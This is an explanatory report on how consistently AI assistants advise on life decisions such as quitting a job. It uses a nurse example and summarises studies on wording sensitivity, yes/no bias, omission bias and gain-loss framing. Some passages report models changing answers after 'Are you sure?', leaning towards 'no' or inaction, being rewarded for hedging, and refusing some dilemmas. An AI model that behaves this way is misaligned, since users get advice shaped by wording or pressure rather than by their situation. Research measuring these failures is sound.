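# Consistency requirements for AI advice on consequential personal decisions

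## What it means for advice to be consistent

People ask AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots that run on large language models, or LLMs) whether to leave a job, end a relationship or stop a treatment. Several studies have found that the recommendation can change with details that should make no difference, such as the wording of the question or a passing remark about the person asking. How stable the advice should be is an open question, and answering it requires a definition of stability precise enough to test.

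A nurse has held the same hospital post for six years. She dislikes her new manager, has enough savings for four months and has no other offer. She could give an assistant these facts and ask either "Should I stay in this job?" or "Should I leave this job?" If the facts favour staying until she has an offer, a consistent adviser answers yes to the first question and no to the second. If the facts leave the adviser unsure, it has to be unsure under both wordings. An adviser that answers yes to both has failed her, because whether she keeps her job would depend on which verb she happened to use.

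Her two prompts form an equivalent pair. They pose the same decision with the same relevant facts and differ only in irrelevant context. (Staying and leaving are taken here as her only choices; if she could also ask for a transfer, a "no" to one question would no longer amount to a "yes" to the other.)

### The requirement

Let x be the facts that bear on the decision, and let c be the context: everything else in the prompt, the conversation so far and any profile the assistant keeps of the user. Context is irrelevant when it gives no reason for a different recommendation. Let r be the recommendation about one fixed action, here leaving, so that r is yes, no or uncertain, and a "yes" to staying counts as a "no" to leaving. The advice is consistent if

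P(r | x, c) = P(r | x, c′)

for every r and for any two irrelevant contexts c and c′. In practice this means asking many times in each context and tallying the answers. The tallies should match.

The definition compares distributions because an assistant does not always answer the same prompt in the same way. It allows this difference, called repeat variation. If the nurse's options are evenly balanced, an assistant that recommends staying half the time and leaving half the time satisfies the equation, as long as the wording of the prompt does not change those proportions. That may not reassure someone who asks only once, and one could reasonably want a separate limit on repeat variation. But repeat variation and sensitivity to wording have different causes, and a developer could not tell from a combined test which one to fix.

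Failures also differ in severity. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts a category change whenever the recommendation differs across a pair, including a move from yes to uncertain, and a direct reversal only when one answer is yes and the other is no. A reversal is plainly worse, but a move from yes to uncertain can still matter a good deal, since the nurse is likely to act differently after hearing "yes, resign" than after hearing "I can't say".

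### Why the same question gets different answers

An LLM writes its reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge early and end in different recommendations. Operators can have the software always take the most likely fragment instead, but replies still vary somewhat because the computers running the model do not reproduce their arithmetic exactly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeatedly ran questions with known answers without the random draw and found that one run was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

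Repeat variation can be much larger on matters of opinion. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an LLM recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, twice. It named the same party both times for 85% of them. The rest got a different recommendation the second time, but each party's share of recommendations was practically identical in the two rounds. Chance has more effect in long exchanges. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes 148 simulated conversations that the researchers ran twice with identical settings; the verdict on the model's behaviour matched in 79.1% of them.

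Advice can also vary with the input, most obviously with the wording of the question, but also with the conversation history. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) asked five models 100 questions about breakups, resignations, children, relocation and investments, and some changed their answers after a follow-up as slight as "Are you sure?" Many assistants also store facts about the user and insert them into later prompts, and the user may not know that these facts are affecting the advice.

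Advice can also change because the model changes. Faghih and colleagues switched on the step-by-step "thinking" mode of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Average accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 3 points, but 25% of the questions became answerable under more wordings than before and 32% under fewer. An update that barely changes average accuracy can therefore change which wordings work, and a person who asks about the same job in March and again in October may be consulting two different versions of the model. The equation above holds the model fixed. Whether advice should also stay stable across versions is harder to say, since a developer may change a model precisely because its old advice was poor.

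### Telling the effect of wording from chance

An assistant's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so one disagreement between its answers to equivalent prompts proves very little. The evaluator has to know how often the assistant disagrees with itself when given the same prompt repeatedly. In the invented example below, two assistants receive each of the nurse's prompts three times, and each answer is recorded as the action it recommends.

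| | "Should I stay?" | "Should I leave?" | Disagreement between repeats of one prompt | Disagreement across the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | stay, stay, stay | uncertain, uncertain, leave | 2 of 6 comparisons (33%) | 9 of 9 comparisons (100%) |
| Assistant B | stay, stay, uncertain | stay, uncertain, uncertain | 4 of 6 comparisons (67%) | 5 of 9 comparisons (56%) |

Three answers to each prompt give three comparisons within each prompt, or six in total, and nine between the prompts. Assistant A's advice changes category in all nine comparisons between the prompts, with three outright reversals, but in only a third of those within a prompt, so its advice depends on the verb. Assistant B is erratic, but no more so between the two wordings than within one of them. An evaluator who had sent B each prompt only once would have had a better than even chance of seeing a category change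 and blaming the wording.

Let p(r) and q(r) be the long-run share of each recommendation r under the two prompts. The expected disagreement across the pair, minus the average disagreement between repeats of one prompt, equals ½ Σ (p(r) − q(r))². This justifies the comparison, because the difference is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. An estimate from three repeats is crude and can be negative, as it is for assistant B, so a serious test needs many scenarios or many repeats. Zhang and colleagues also used three repeats, but over 32 scenarios, four probability levels and three models. Repeats of one prompt disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the same odds appeared once as a gain and once as a loss.

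Getting nearly the same answer each time a request is repeated is no evidence that a model is consistent. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests a case similar to the stay-or-leave pair, in which models judge a statement and its complement, and the two judgements should sum to one. Averaging over repeated draws reduced the discrepancy for Meta's Llama only from 0.184 to 0.168. When Qwen was given evidence, all 80 draws of each request were identical, so there was no random variation for averaging to remove. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports the same problem in a scientific task, where models ranked genes from a fixed table. For some models, a small change of emphasis in the prompt produced lists with almost nothing in common, even where repeating each prompt gave highly stable lists.

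### Which details are irrelevant

The equation is easy to state because it hides its difficulty in the word "irrelevant". Context comes in at least three grades.

Two versions of a question can differ in logically equivalent wording, such as "stay" and "leave", or a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. They can also differ in details that have no bearing on the decision, such as the nurse mentioning that she is typing on a train. Other details have a weak but real bearing. If the nurse adds that her sister thinks she should go, that opinion is weak evidence, because the sister knows her and has heard about the manager for months.

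*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar graded series of details. It placed a short text before questions with no single right answer and measured how much the reasoning in the reply changed. Filler words and stray punctuation had no significant effect, while disclosures of major life events, such as bereavement or serious illness, had large effects. Personal attributes such as age, occupation and disability had intermediate effects, on questions chosen so that those attributes should not matter. Three annotators all had to agree that a question did not depend on who was asking, and a further check on particular pairings of question and attribute still removed 13% of the data. People have to judge case by case whether a detail is irrelevant, and they do not always agree.

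Disputes arise over weak evidence because the advice doesn't have to stay the same when such evidence is added. The sister's opinion may properly shift the advice a little, but nobody can say exactly how much. Even a full reversal doesn't prove a fault if the reasons for staying and leaving are almost balanced, though it would be absurd if they strongly favored one side. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to know how the reasons compare, which is what the nurse was asking. A developer can therefore defend nearly any shift by calling the detail relevant, and a critic can condemn nearly any shift by calling it irrelevant. An evaluator can still require that weaker evidence move the advice less, so that the sister's opinion has less effect than a firm job offer would.

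Even the wording of a question may carry evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that logical equivalence is too weak a condition. They require information equivalence, which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's wording. A nurse who types "Should I leave?" may have been thinking about leaving, and an assistant could fairly take that as a hint about her preferences. But the hint supports only a small adjustment to the advice, not a yes to both questions, because what she is considering doesn't settle what she should do.

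### The invariance principle

The requirement adapts an old principle from decision theory called invariance, which holds that different representations of the same choice should yield the same preference. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman set out the principle, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called extensionality, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). In their best-known medical example, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when the statistics were given as survival rates, and 44% did when the same statistics were given as death rates. Their earlier paper, *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), provides a usable test of equivalence. If people recognise two versions as the same problem when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see them separately. Kahneman and Tversky considered invariance "normatively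 essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

Philosophers have since loosened the principle. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, argues that many apparent framing effects do not violate it, because people with imperfect knowledge may not recognise two descriptions as equivalent. *Against extensionality* goes further and defends some framing effects as rational. Both arguments are about people making their own choices. Someone torn between two descriptions of her job can at least consider both. An AI adviser is in a different position, because the user sees only the answer to the question she typed, not the answer she would have received had she worded it differently.

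### When nobody knows the right answer

Evaluators can seldom check whether advice on a personal decision is right, so consistency matters more than it does for most tasks. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs as Oracles* that typical questions such as "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" have no agreed ground truth, because the answer depends on the person's values, on changing circumstances and on incomplete information. The outcome does not settle the question either, because someone who resigns and is happy never learns how they would have felt had they stayed.

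The main reason to test advice for consistency is that an evaluator can do so without knowing which advice is right. If an assistant reliably tells the nurse to stay under one wording and to leave under the other, the evaluator can conclude that something other than her situation is driving the advice.

A consistency test can't show that advice is good, because advice can be perfectly consistent and still bad. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four LLMs with the top-rated human replies to 11,565 posts asking for advice. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called this abuse and told her to leave. The LLM reply asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel. A popular comment is not a professional judgement, but a frank talk with a controlling partner may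 put her at risk. A model that suggested one however the post was worded would still pass any consistency test.

An assistant that always replies "it depends" would pass too, and graders may reward it. In the free-response part of Cahyono and Subramanian's study, the grading scheme favoured open questions and marked down firm instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which asked six or more questions in half its replies, scored 100% for safety. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku came last with 90%, in part because it told people in clearly abusive relationships to break up.

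### How often people ask

Surveys and usage records suggest that these requests are common, though the sources define them differently. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter did so daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. One in five used them for medical advice, according to Good Morning America's account of the survey. A May 2026 Elon University poll, reported in Newsday, found that 27% of Americans asked chatbots personal, emotional or social questions, a broad group that included people looking for entertainment. Nearly 60% of those users, or about one US adult in six, called chatbots very or moderately helpful with personal decisions.

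Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to counting conversations about consequential personal decisions. The company randomly sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026, removed repeat users to leave about 639,000, and used a classifier to find people asking what they themselves should do. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Not all of them concern large or irreversible choices, and Claude's users are not representative of the public.

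Requests for a verdict may also be growing. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 regular users donated from their chat histories. Among messages on personal and subjective matters, the odds that a person wanted a judgement, a decision or finished text, rather than help working the matter out, rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, but the number of messages each person sent doubled every year, so the number of requests rose too. The sample was small, and the researchers had recruited people who already used assistants for personal questions.

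## Moral dilemmas where the answer depends on how yes and no are asked

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question several ways and started a new conversation each time, all on 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, in well-written paragraphs either way. The paper does not report how often a single wording produced both answers, so the contradiction could have come from the changes in wording or from variation between answers to the same wording.

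They then tested whether such advice affects its readers. A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each one a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging, each participant read one of six real ChatGPT answers, three for the sacrifice and three against. Half the participants were told that the answer came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that it came from a "moral advisor".

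The advice shifted judgments in both versions. Most people ordinarily reject pushing the stranger, but in the bridge version the majority agreed with whichever advice they were given. Advice attributed to ChatGPT had about as much influence as advice attributed to an advisor, though it may have had slightly less in the bridge version (p = 0.054).

Most participants did not notice the advice's influence on them. When asked whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. The advice was randomly assigned, so if participants were right about themselves, the judgments they said they would have made without it should have been similar across groups. But those judgments still varied with the advice they had read. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that other people would have judged the same way without the advice.

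The experiment has two weaknesses. The analysis covered only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. The researchers preregistered this rule, but people who remember the advice may also be the ones it influences most. Every participant also received advice, so the experiment measured the difference between the two kinds of advice but not the effect of either compared with no advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, including on some decisions outside morality. However, decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence, and advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect.

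### A lean towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Krügel and colleagues had shown that the advice varied, but not why. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two patterns. They first compared LLMs with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Thirteen set a moral rule against the greater good, as in assisted suicide or whistleblowing, and nine set self-interest against the common good, as in saving water during a drought. The researchers then repeated the comparison with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and again with 491 participants and everyday cases from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases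 in AI’s moral advice*.

One regularity was omission bias, a tendency to prefer inaction even when acting would do no more harm. The models showed it more strongly than people do. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example close to the nurse's, in which you hate your job but it helps a lot of people. In such dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before. Cheung and colleagues report that the models were more altruistic than people, and on these figures the difference came from cases where the altruistic option was to change nothing.

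Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. For example, if your roommate needed help while you were on an important call, these models tended to say no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit cases, the gap between the two ways of asking averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

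Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The evidence comes from one family of models, but the explanation is plausible because developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who sees one cautious "no" has no reason to object to it unless they also see the "no" to the opposite question.

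### What a one-word answer contains

Suppose an assistant is asked "Do you approve of this? Answer yes or no" and replies "no". It may have chosen that answer because it rejects the proposal, because it favors the word "no", or because it favors the last option in the prompt. If it also replies "no" to "Do you oppose this?", something is wrong, but the two replies can't show which of the three is responsible.

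Huang (2026) separated them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study put 20 dilemmas, most from Cheung and colleagues' materials, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It ran the models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model could do before answering. In total, it made 1.35 million separate requests, mostly in July and August 2026. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

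In each dilemma Huang designates one course of action, the one that a simple weighing of costs and benefits would favour, and records how often the model endorses it. Let p₊ be that share when endorsing the course takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the share when endorsing it takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Both run from −1 to +1. The stance, z, is how strongly the model favours the course once any pull towards one answer has cancelled out. The bias, b, is that pull once the stance has cancelled out, and a negative b means a pull towards "no". Three invented models show how the numbers behave:

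| | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent model | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Model that leans towards "no" | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Model that always says "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The coherent model and the one that leans towards "no" have the same stance, slightly in favour. But someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would get a yes 60% of the time from the coherent model and 30% of the time from the other.

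The formula also changes how an earlier result looks. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid, and concluded that in English they lean towards "no" whatever "no" means. But for the question "Do you disagree?", Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had earlier chosen the *opposite* option in a neutral version. Pairing the "agree" and "disagree" counts instead gives a b between +0.20 and +0.30, a lean towards "yes", for four of the five models, and close to zero for GPT-4o. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with 2,279 of 3,394 statements and also disagreed with 2,004 of them. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Huang's models also leaned in both directions, so "LLMs tend to say no" is true only of some models on some questions.

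### Separating the word from its position

The order of the options is the easiest thing to vary. Huang asked every question once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Position favours "no" in one order and "yes" in the other, so its effect cancels out when b is averaged over the two, leaving the effect of the word itself. Half the difference between the two values of b is the effect of position.

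Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest bias in the study. In the usual "yes or no" order, b was −0.91, close to that of a model that always says "no". Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for whichever option came last accounted for −0.21. With the order reversed, the two preferences oppose each other and b is about −0.48, so an evaluator who wrote "no or yes" would have measured roughly half the bias. These figures are less reliable than the number of requests suggests, because Sonnet 4.5 often did not reply in the required form, and only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete. Other models are also sensitive to such details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers,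 and concluded that earlier findings about LLMs' moral views could not be upheld.

A preference for the word "yes" is harder to separate from a preference for affirming, because affirming in a yes/no question means saying "yes". Huang therefore had models answer in code, for instance "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order, giving eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels out any preference for a letter or a position and leaves a preference for affirming or denying, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

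OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, answering without reasoning, had a verdict attachment of +0.42. Half the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed, so a coherent model would have affirmed half of them, but Luna affirmed about 71%. Luna would have passed an ordinary test with flipped yes/no questions, where its b was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. That test would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

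It is not entirely clear why the ordinary test misses the lean. A yes/no question measures only the combined effect of a lean towards affirming and a lean towards the word itself, so a lean towards the word "no" could cancel a lean towards affirming. Huang does not show that this happened in Luna. Having to translate an answer into a code may also produce the lean, since every version that revealed it required translation into letters, numerals, signs or foreign words.

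The result also depends on how the evaluator flips the question. Huang's main test changes one verb, "approve" to "oppose", while Cheung and colleagues rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action. When Huang reran the test on Luna in that style, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters. Across three sets of labels it fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. A lean towards the word "no" also appeared, growing from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias went from −0.91 to −0.96. The nurse's two questions, whether to stay and whether to leave, also ask about opposite courses of action. For her, Luna's hidden lean towards affirming would probably matter less than a lean towards "no", which an ordinary test can detect if it rewrites the question as she did.

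### Why the bias is worst on close calls

An evaluator can also miss a bias by choosing easy questions. When Huang's models strongly favoured one course, both wordings usually produced the same verdict. When they were nearly undecided, the wordings produced very different ones. Huang models this as

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's stance is θ, and Huang measures it separately by having the model rate how acceptable each course is. The wording shifts that stance up or down by m, and s sets how gradually the answers move from one course to the other as the stance changes.

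With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. For a model that strongly favours the course (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The model is equally susceptible to wording in both cases, but an evaluator who used only clear-cut dilemmas would barely detect it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning both showed almost no bias on average, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for Gemini, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4-mini, so GPT-5.4-mini's result is much better evidence of stability. People who ask an assistant about a resignation or a breakup presumably do not find the decision obvious, so a test of easy cases would understate how often wording affects the advice they get.

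Reasoning before answering helps, but unevenly. It cut Sonnet 4.5's bias from −0.91 to −0.22, and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small biases of any kind. In Luna, more reasoning roughly halved verdict attachment, to +0.22, but the ordinary flipped-question result stayed at about −0.08, so an evaluator using only that result would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. Huang measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August, under the same model name and with reasoning off. The effect of the options' order roughly halved between the two measurements, but the flipped-question result was −0.273 both times, so it did not show this change either.

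### Inaction or the word "no"

Testing for omission bias requires a different kind of pair, in which the outcomes stay fixed while the default changes. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 such pairs. In one, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it, and you are with a friend who knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your word, and you are asked whether you will have the deer put down. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you are asked whether you will step in to stop it. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and ends its suffering in the second. A model that answers "no" both times cannot be basing its answers on a view about what should happen to the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

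Across eight models, the rate ranged from 6% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family, especially in Llama 3.1, where the rate fell from 49% to 11%. The scenarios were unusually contentious because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which an LLM playing five schools of moral philosophy gave conflicting answers. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had built. A low rate doesn't guarantee coherence, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" in both situations in 23% of pairs, and so recommended intervening whatever the outcome.

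In this design, though, "no" always means doing nothing, so the results cannot show whether a model favours inaction or the word "no". The table below adds two questions that Lee and colleagues did not ask and gives the answers of three imaginary advisers.

| Situation | Question | Favours inaction | Favours the word "no" | Favours ending the suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you tell your friend to do it? | no | no | yes |
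| Friend is waiting | Will you keep silent? | yes | no | no |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | no | no | no |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend do it? | yes | no | yes |

An adviser that favours inaction and one that favours the word "no" give different answers only on the added questions. Some models do lean towards the word "no", so the published rates may overstate how much models favour inaction.

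There is also a case for letting the default affect the advice. An operation is usually scheduled because a doctor thought it advisable, so a patient who asks about a scheduled operation gives the assistant relevant information. This could justify the behaviour that worries Lee and colleagues, where an assistant advises going ahead with a scheduled operation but advises against arranging the same operation if it is not scheduled. The defence fails when the default carries no such information. If the nurse were choosing between two jobs with identical prospects and moving had no downside, an assistant that leaned towards inaction would advise her to keep whichever job she already had.

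Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. On average, omission bias fell when they asked the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle and then apply it. The bias got worse when they asked for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it, or asked the model to imagine the mirrored situation. They suggest that once a model has answered "no", further reasoning tends to justify that answer. Even the two helpful prompts changed some answers from "no" in both situations to "yes" in both, which is also inconsistent.

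### Forced answers and open conversation

A sceptic can reply that all this has little to do with advice. Nobody who is thinking of leaving a partner asks for a one-word answer, and few people ever face a choice like the trolley problem. Training data probably include many of the classic dilemmas, so a model's answers to them may be a poor guide to how it treats a new problem.

The best support for this reply comes from Huang's own study. In one part, models read the scenario and the two courses of action, then said in their own words what they would do. They were told not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model recorded the course chosen in each reply. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. When models from two companies classified the same replies, they agreed on 99.3% of them and never recorded opposite choices.

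These free-text decisions also matched the graded scale, on which the model had rated each course's acceptability in 24 different ways. Across dilemmas, the correlation between the two was 0.87 for the typical configuration. The free-text decisions correlated equally well with z, the yes/no stance with the bias removed. The free-text and graded methods probably agree because the bias affects neither. A model that names an action in a sentence does not have to choose between "yes" and "no", and the transcribing model only has to identify the decision. On the graded scale, Huang reversed the direction of the numbers and had both courses rated, so a preference for high numbers would cancel out. The models apparently had fairly stable views on these dilemmas, and the one-word format distorted them. However, a correlation shows only that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, and one method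 could still favour a course slightly more than the other throughout.

That is good evidence against reading a model's values off a single yes/no answer, but weaker evidence that conversations are safe. Huang's free-text prompts asked what the model would do, whereas people often ask "Should I leave?", which already contains a proposal to accept or reject, and get several paragraphs in reply. Krügel and colleagues used open prompts, and the paragraphs they got in reply contradicted each other, although these came from the first public version of ChatGPT. Cheung and colleagues found the biases in the Reddit dilemmas as well as in textbook cases. A model's isolated answers may also be a poor guide in either direction, since in an experiment on charitable donations, the advice that models gave in conversation differed from what they said when asked in isolation.

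Huang's method would suit a more realistic test. An evaluator could ask an assistant both of the nurse's questions many times, without limiting the length of its replies, and have a second model record only whether each reply advised her to stay, advised her to leave, or did neither.

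## The same odds described as a gain or as a loss

A person asking about a treatment or an investment may give the odds as the chance that it will work or the chance that it will fail. The choice of wording changed which cancer treatment people preferred in a 1982 experiment, and it also changes the advice that LLMs give.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

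| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, at one year, at five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, by one year, by five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately but saves more over five years. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of all respondents chose surgery when they saw survival figures and 58% when they saw deaths. The wider gap given earlier, from Tversky and Kahneman's retelling, covers only about half the respondents. The wording also affected doctors' choices. In the version retold in *Puzzle*, a teaching example on Statistics.com, 84% of the doctors chose surgery after reading of 90% survival in the first month, but only 50% did after reading of 10% mortality.

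Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the wording matters because reducing the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, that people misread the death figures. These are cumulative, so the 32 patients who die by one year include the 10 who die during surgery, but a hasty reader may add 10, 32 and 66 and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. When they repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, 81% chose surgery when given the survival figures and 20% when given the death figures, and several participants complained about the arithmetic. In a second study, they gave the deaths as 10, then 22 more, then 34 more. The effect vanished, with 73% choosing surgery in one version and 71% in the other.

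Part of the famous result may therefore come from misreading the table. It is hard to say how much, because two earlier attempts to present the deaths more clearly had conflicting results, and the effect among the Italian students was much larger than the original effect. Misreading is less likely to be the cause when the question contains a single percentage, as in the tests of LLMs below.

Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, uses surgery to illustrate the earlier point that wording can carry evidence. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation still needs to know how many survive without it, and a doctor who chooses the survival wording may be hinting that the operation improves the odds. Gigerenzer also cites a review of 40 framing studies, which found a framing effect for surgery but not for medication or immunisation, and none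 in the studies of real decisions.

### A benchmark of 240 decisions

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested AI models on clinical cases built around ten cognitive biases and concluded that the models were prone to human-like biases. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests only one of these biases, gain-loss framing, but includes decisions outside medicine. Its 240 scenarios are divided equally among health, finance, education and career, and legal and consumer rights.

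Each scenario began as a structured outline listing the action being considered, its possible benefit and downside, the uncertain outcome and the reason the stakes are high. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted 288 candidates, and the researchers chose and refined 60 for each area. They then put each scenario into fixed sentence templates, with the chance of a good outcome set at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and worded as a gain, as a loss or neutrally, which produced 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions of every scenario described the same decision and that neither added alarming or reassuring language.

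In one scenario, the gain and loss versions both open with "I am considering quitting my part-time job to prepare for an important exam" and close with "What should I do?", and differ only in the sentence between. The gain version gives a 60% chance "that it will lead to a positive education or career outcome", while the loss version gives a 40% chance "that it will not lead to a positive education or career ...". The neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome as 60%. Since this also describes the chance of success, the neutral version is not a true midpoint, and the main comparison is between gain and loss.

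The researchers sent each prompt separately, so no model received the same question twice in one conversation. They set the temperature, which controls random variation in replies, to zero. Each model had to return a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a short explanation, and scores from 1 to 5 for the risk of the action, the model's confidence and how strongly the reply supported a concrete course of action.

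Across the seven models, the recommendation changed category in 2,153 of 6,644 complete comparisons (32.4%). It reversed between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%).

| Model | Category change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
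| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |

Without GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of OpenAI's three models, the average falls to about 27%. Capability alone doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer models by the time the benchmark appeared, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants people now use.

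In the repeated runs described earlier, opposite wordings produced different recommendations about five times as often as identical prompts did, so chance could explain only a small part of the changes. For those runs, the researchers rewrote some of the scenarios to sound more like ordinary messages. The average rate of change was about the same as with the fixed templates, but the rates for individual models shifted considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed category in 32% of these comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14%, the reverse of their order in the table. The scenarios differed as well as the style, so it is unclear which caused the shifts, but a buyer choosing between two assistants should not rely on the ranking.

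### A drift in caution or a change of advice

Of the 2,153 category changes, 98.1% involved "uncertain", and in the great majority of these the loss wording produced the less favourable advice. The advice went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 comparisons, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. The loss wording produced the more favourable advice in only 129 of the changes involving "uncertain". Random variation would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction.

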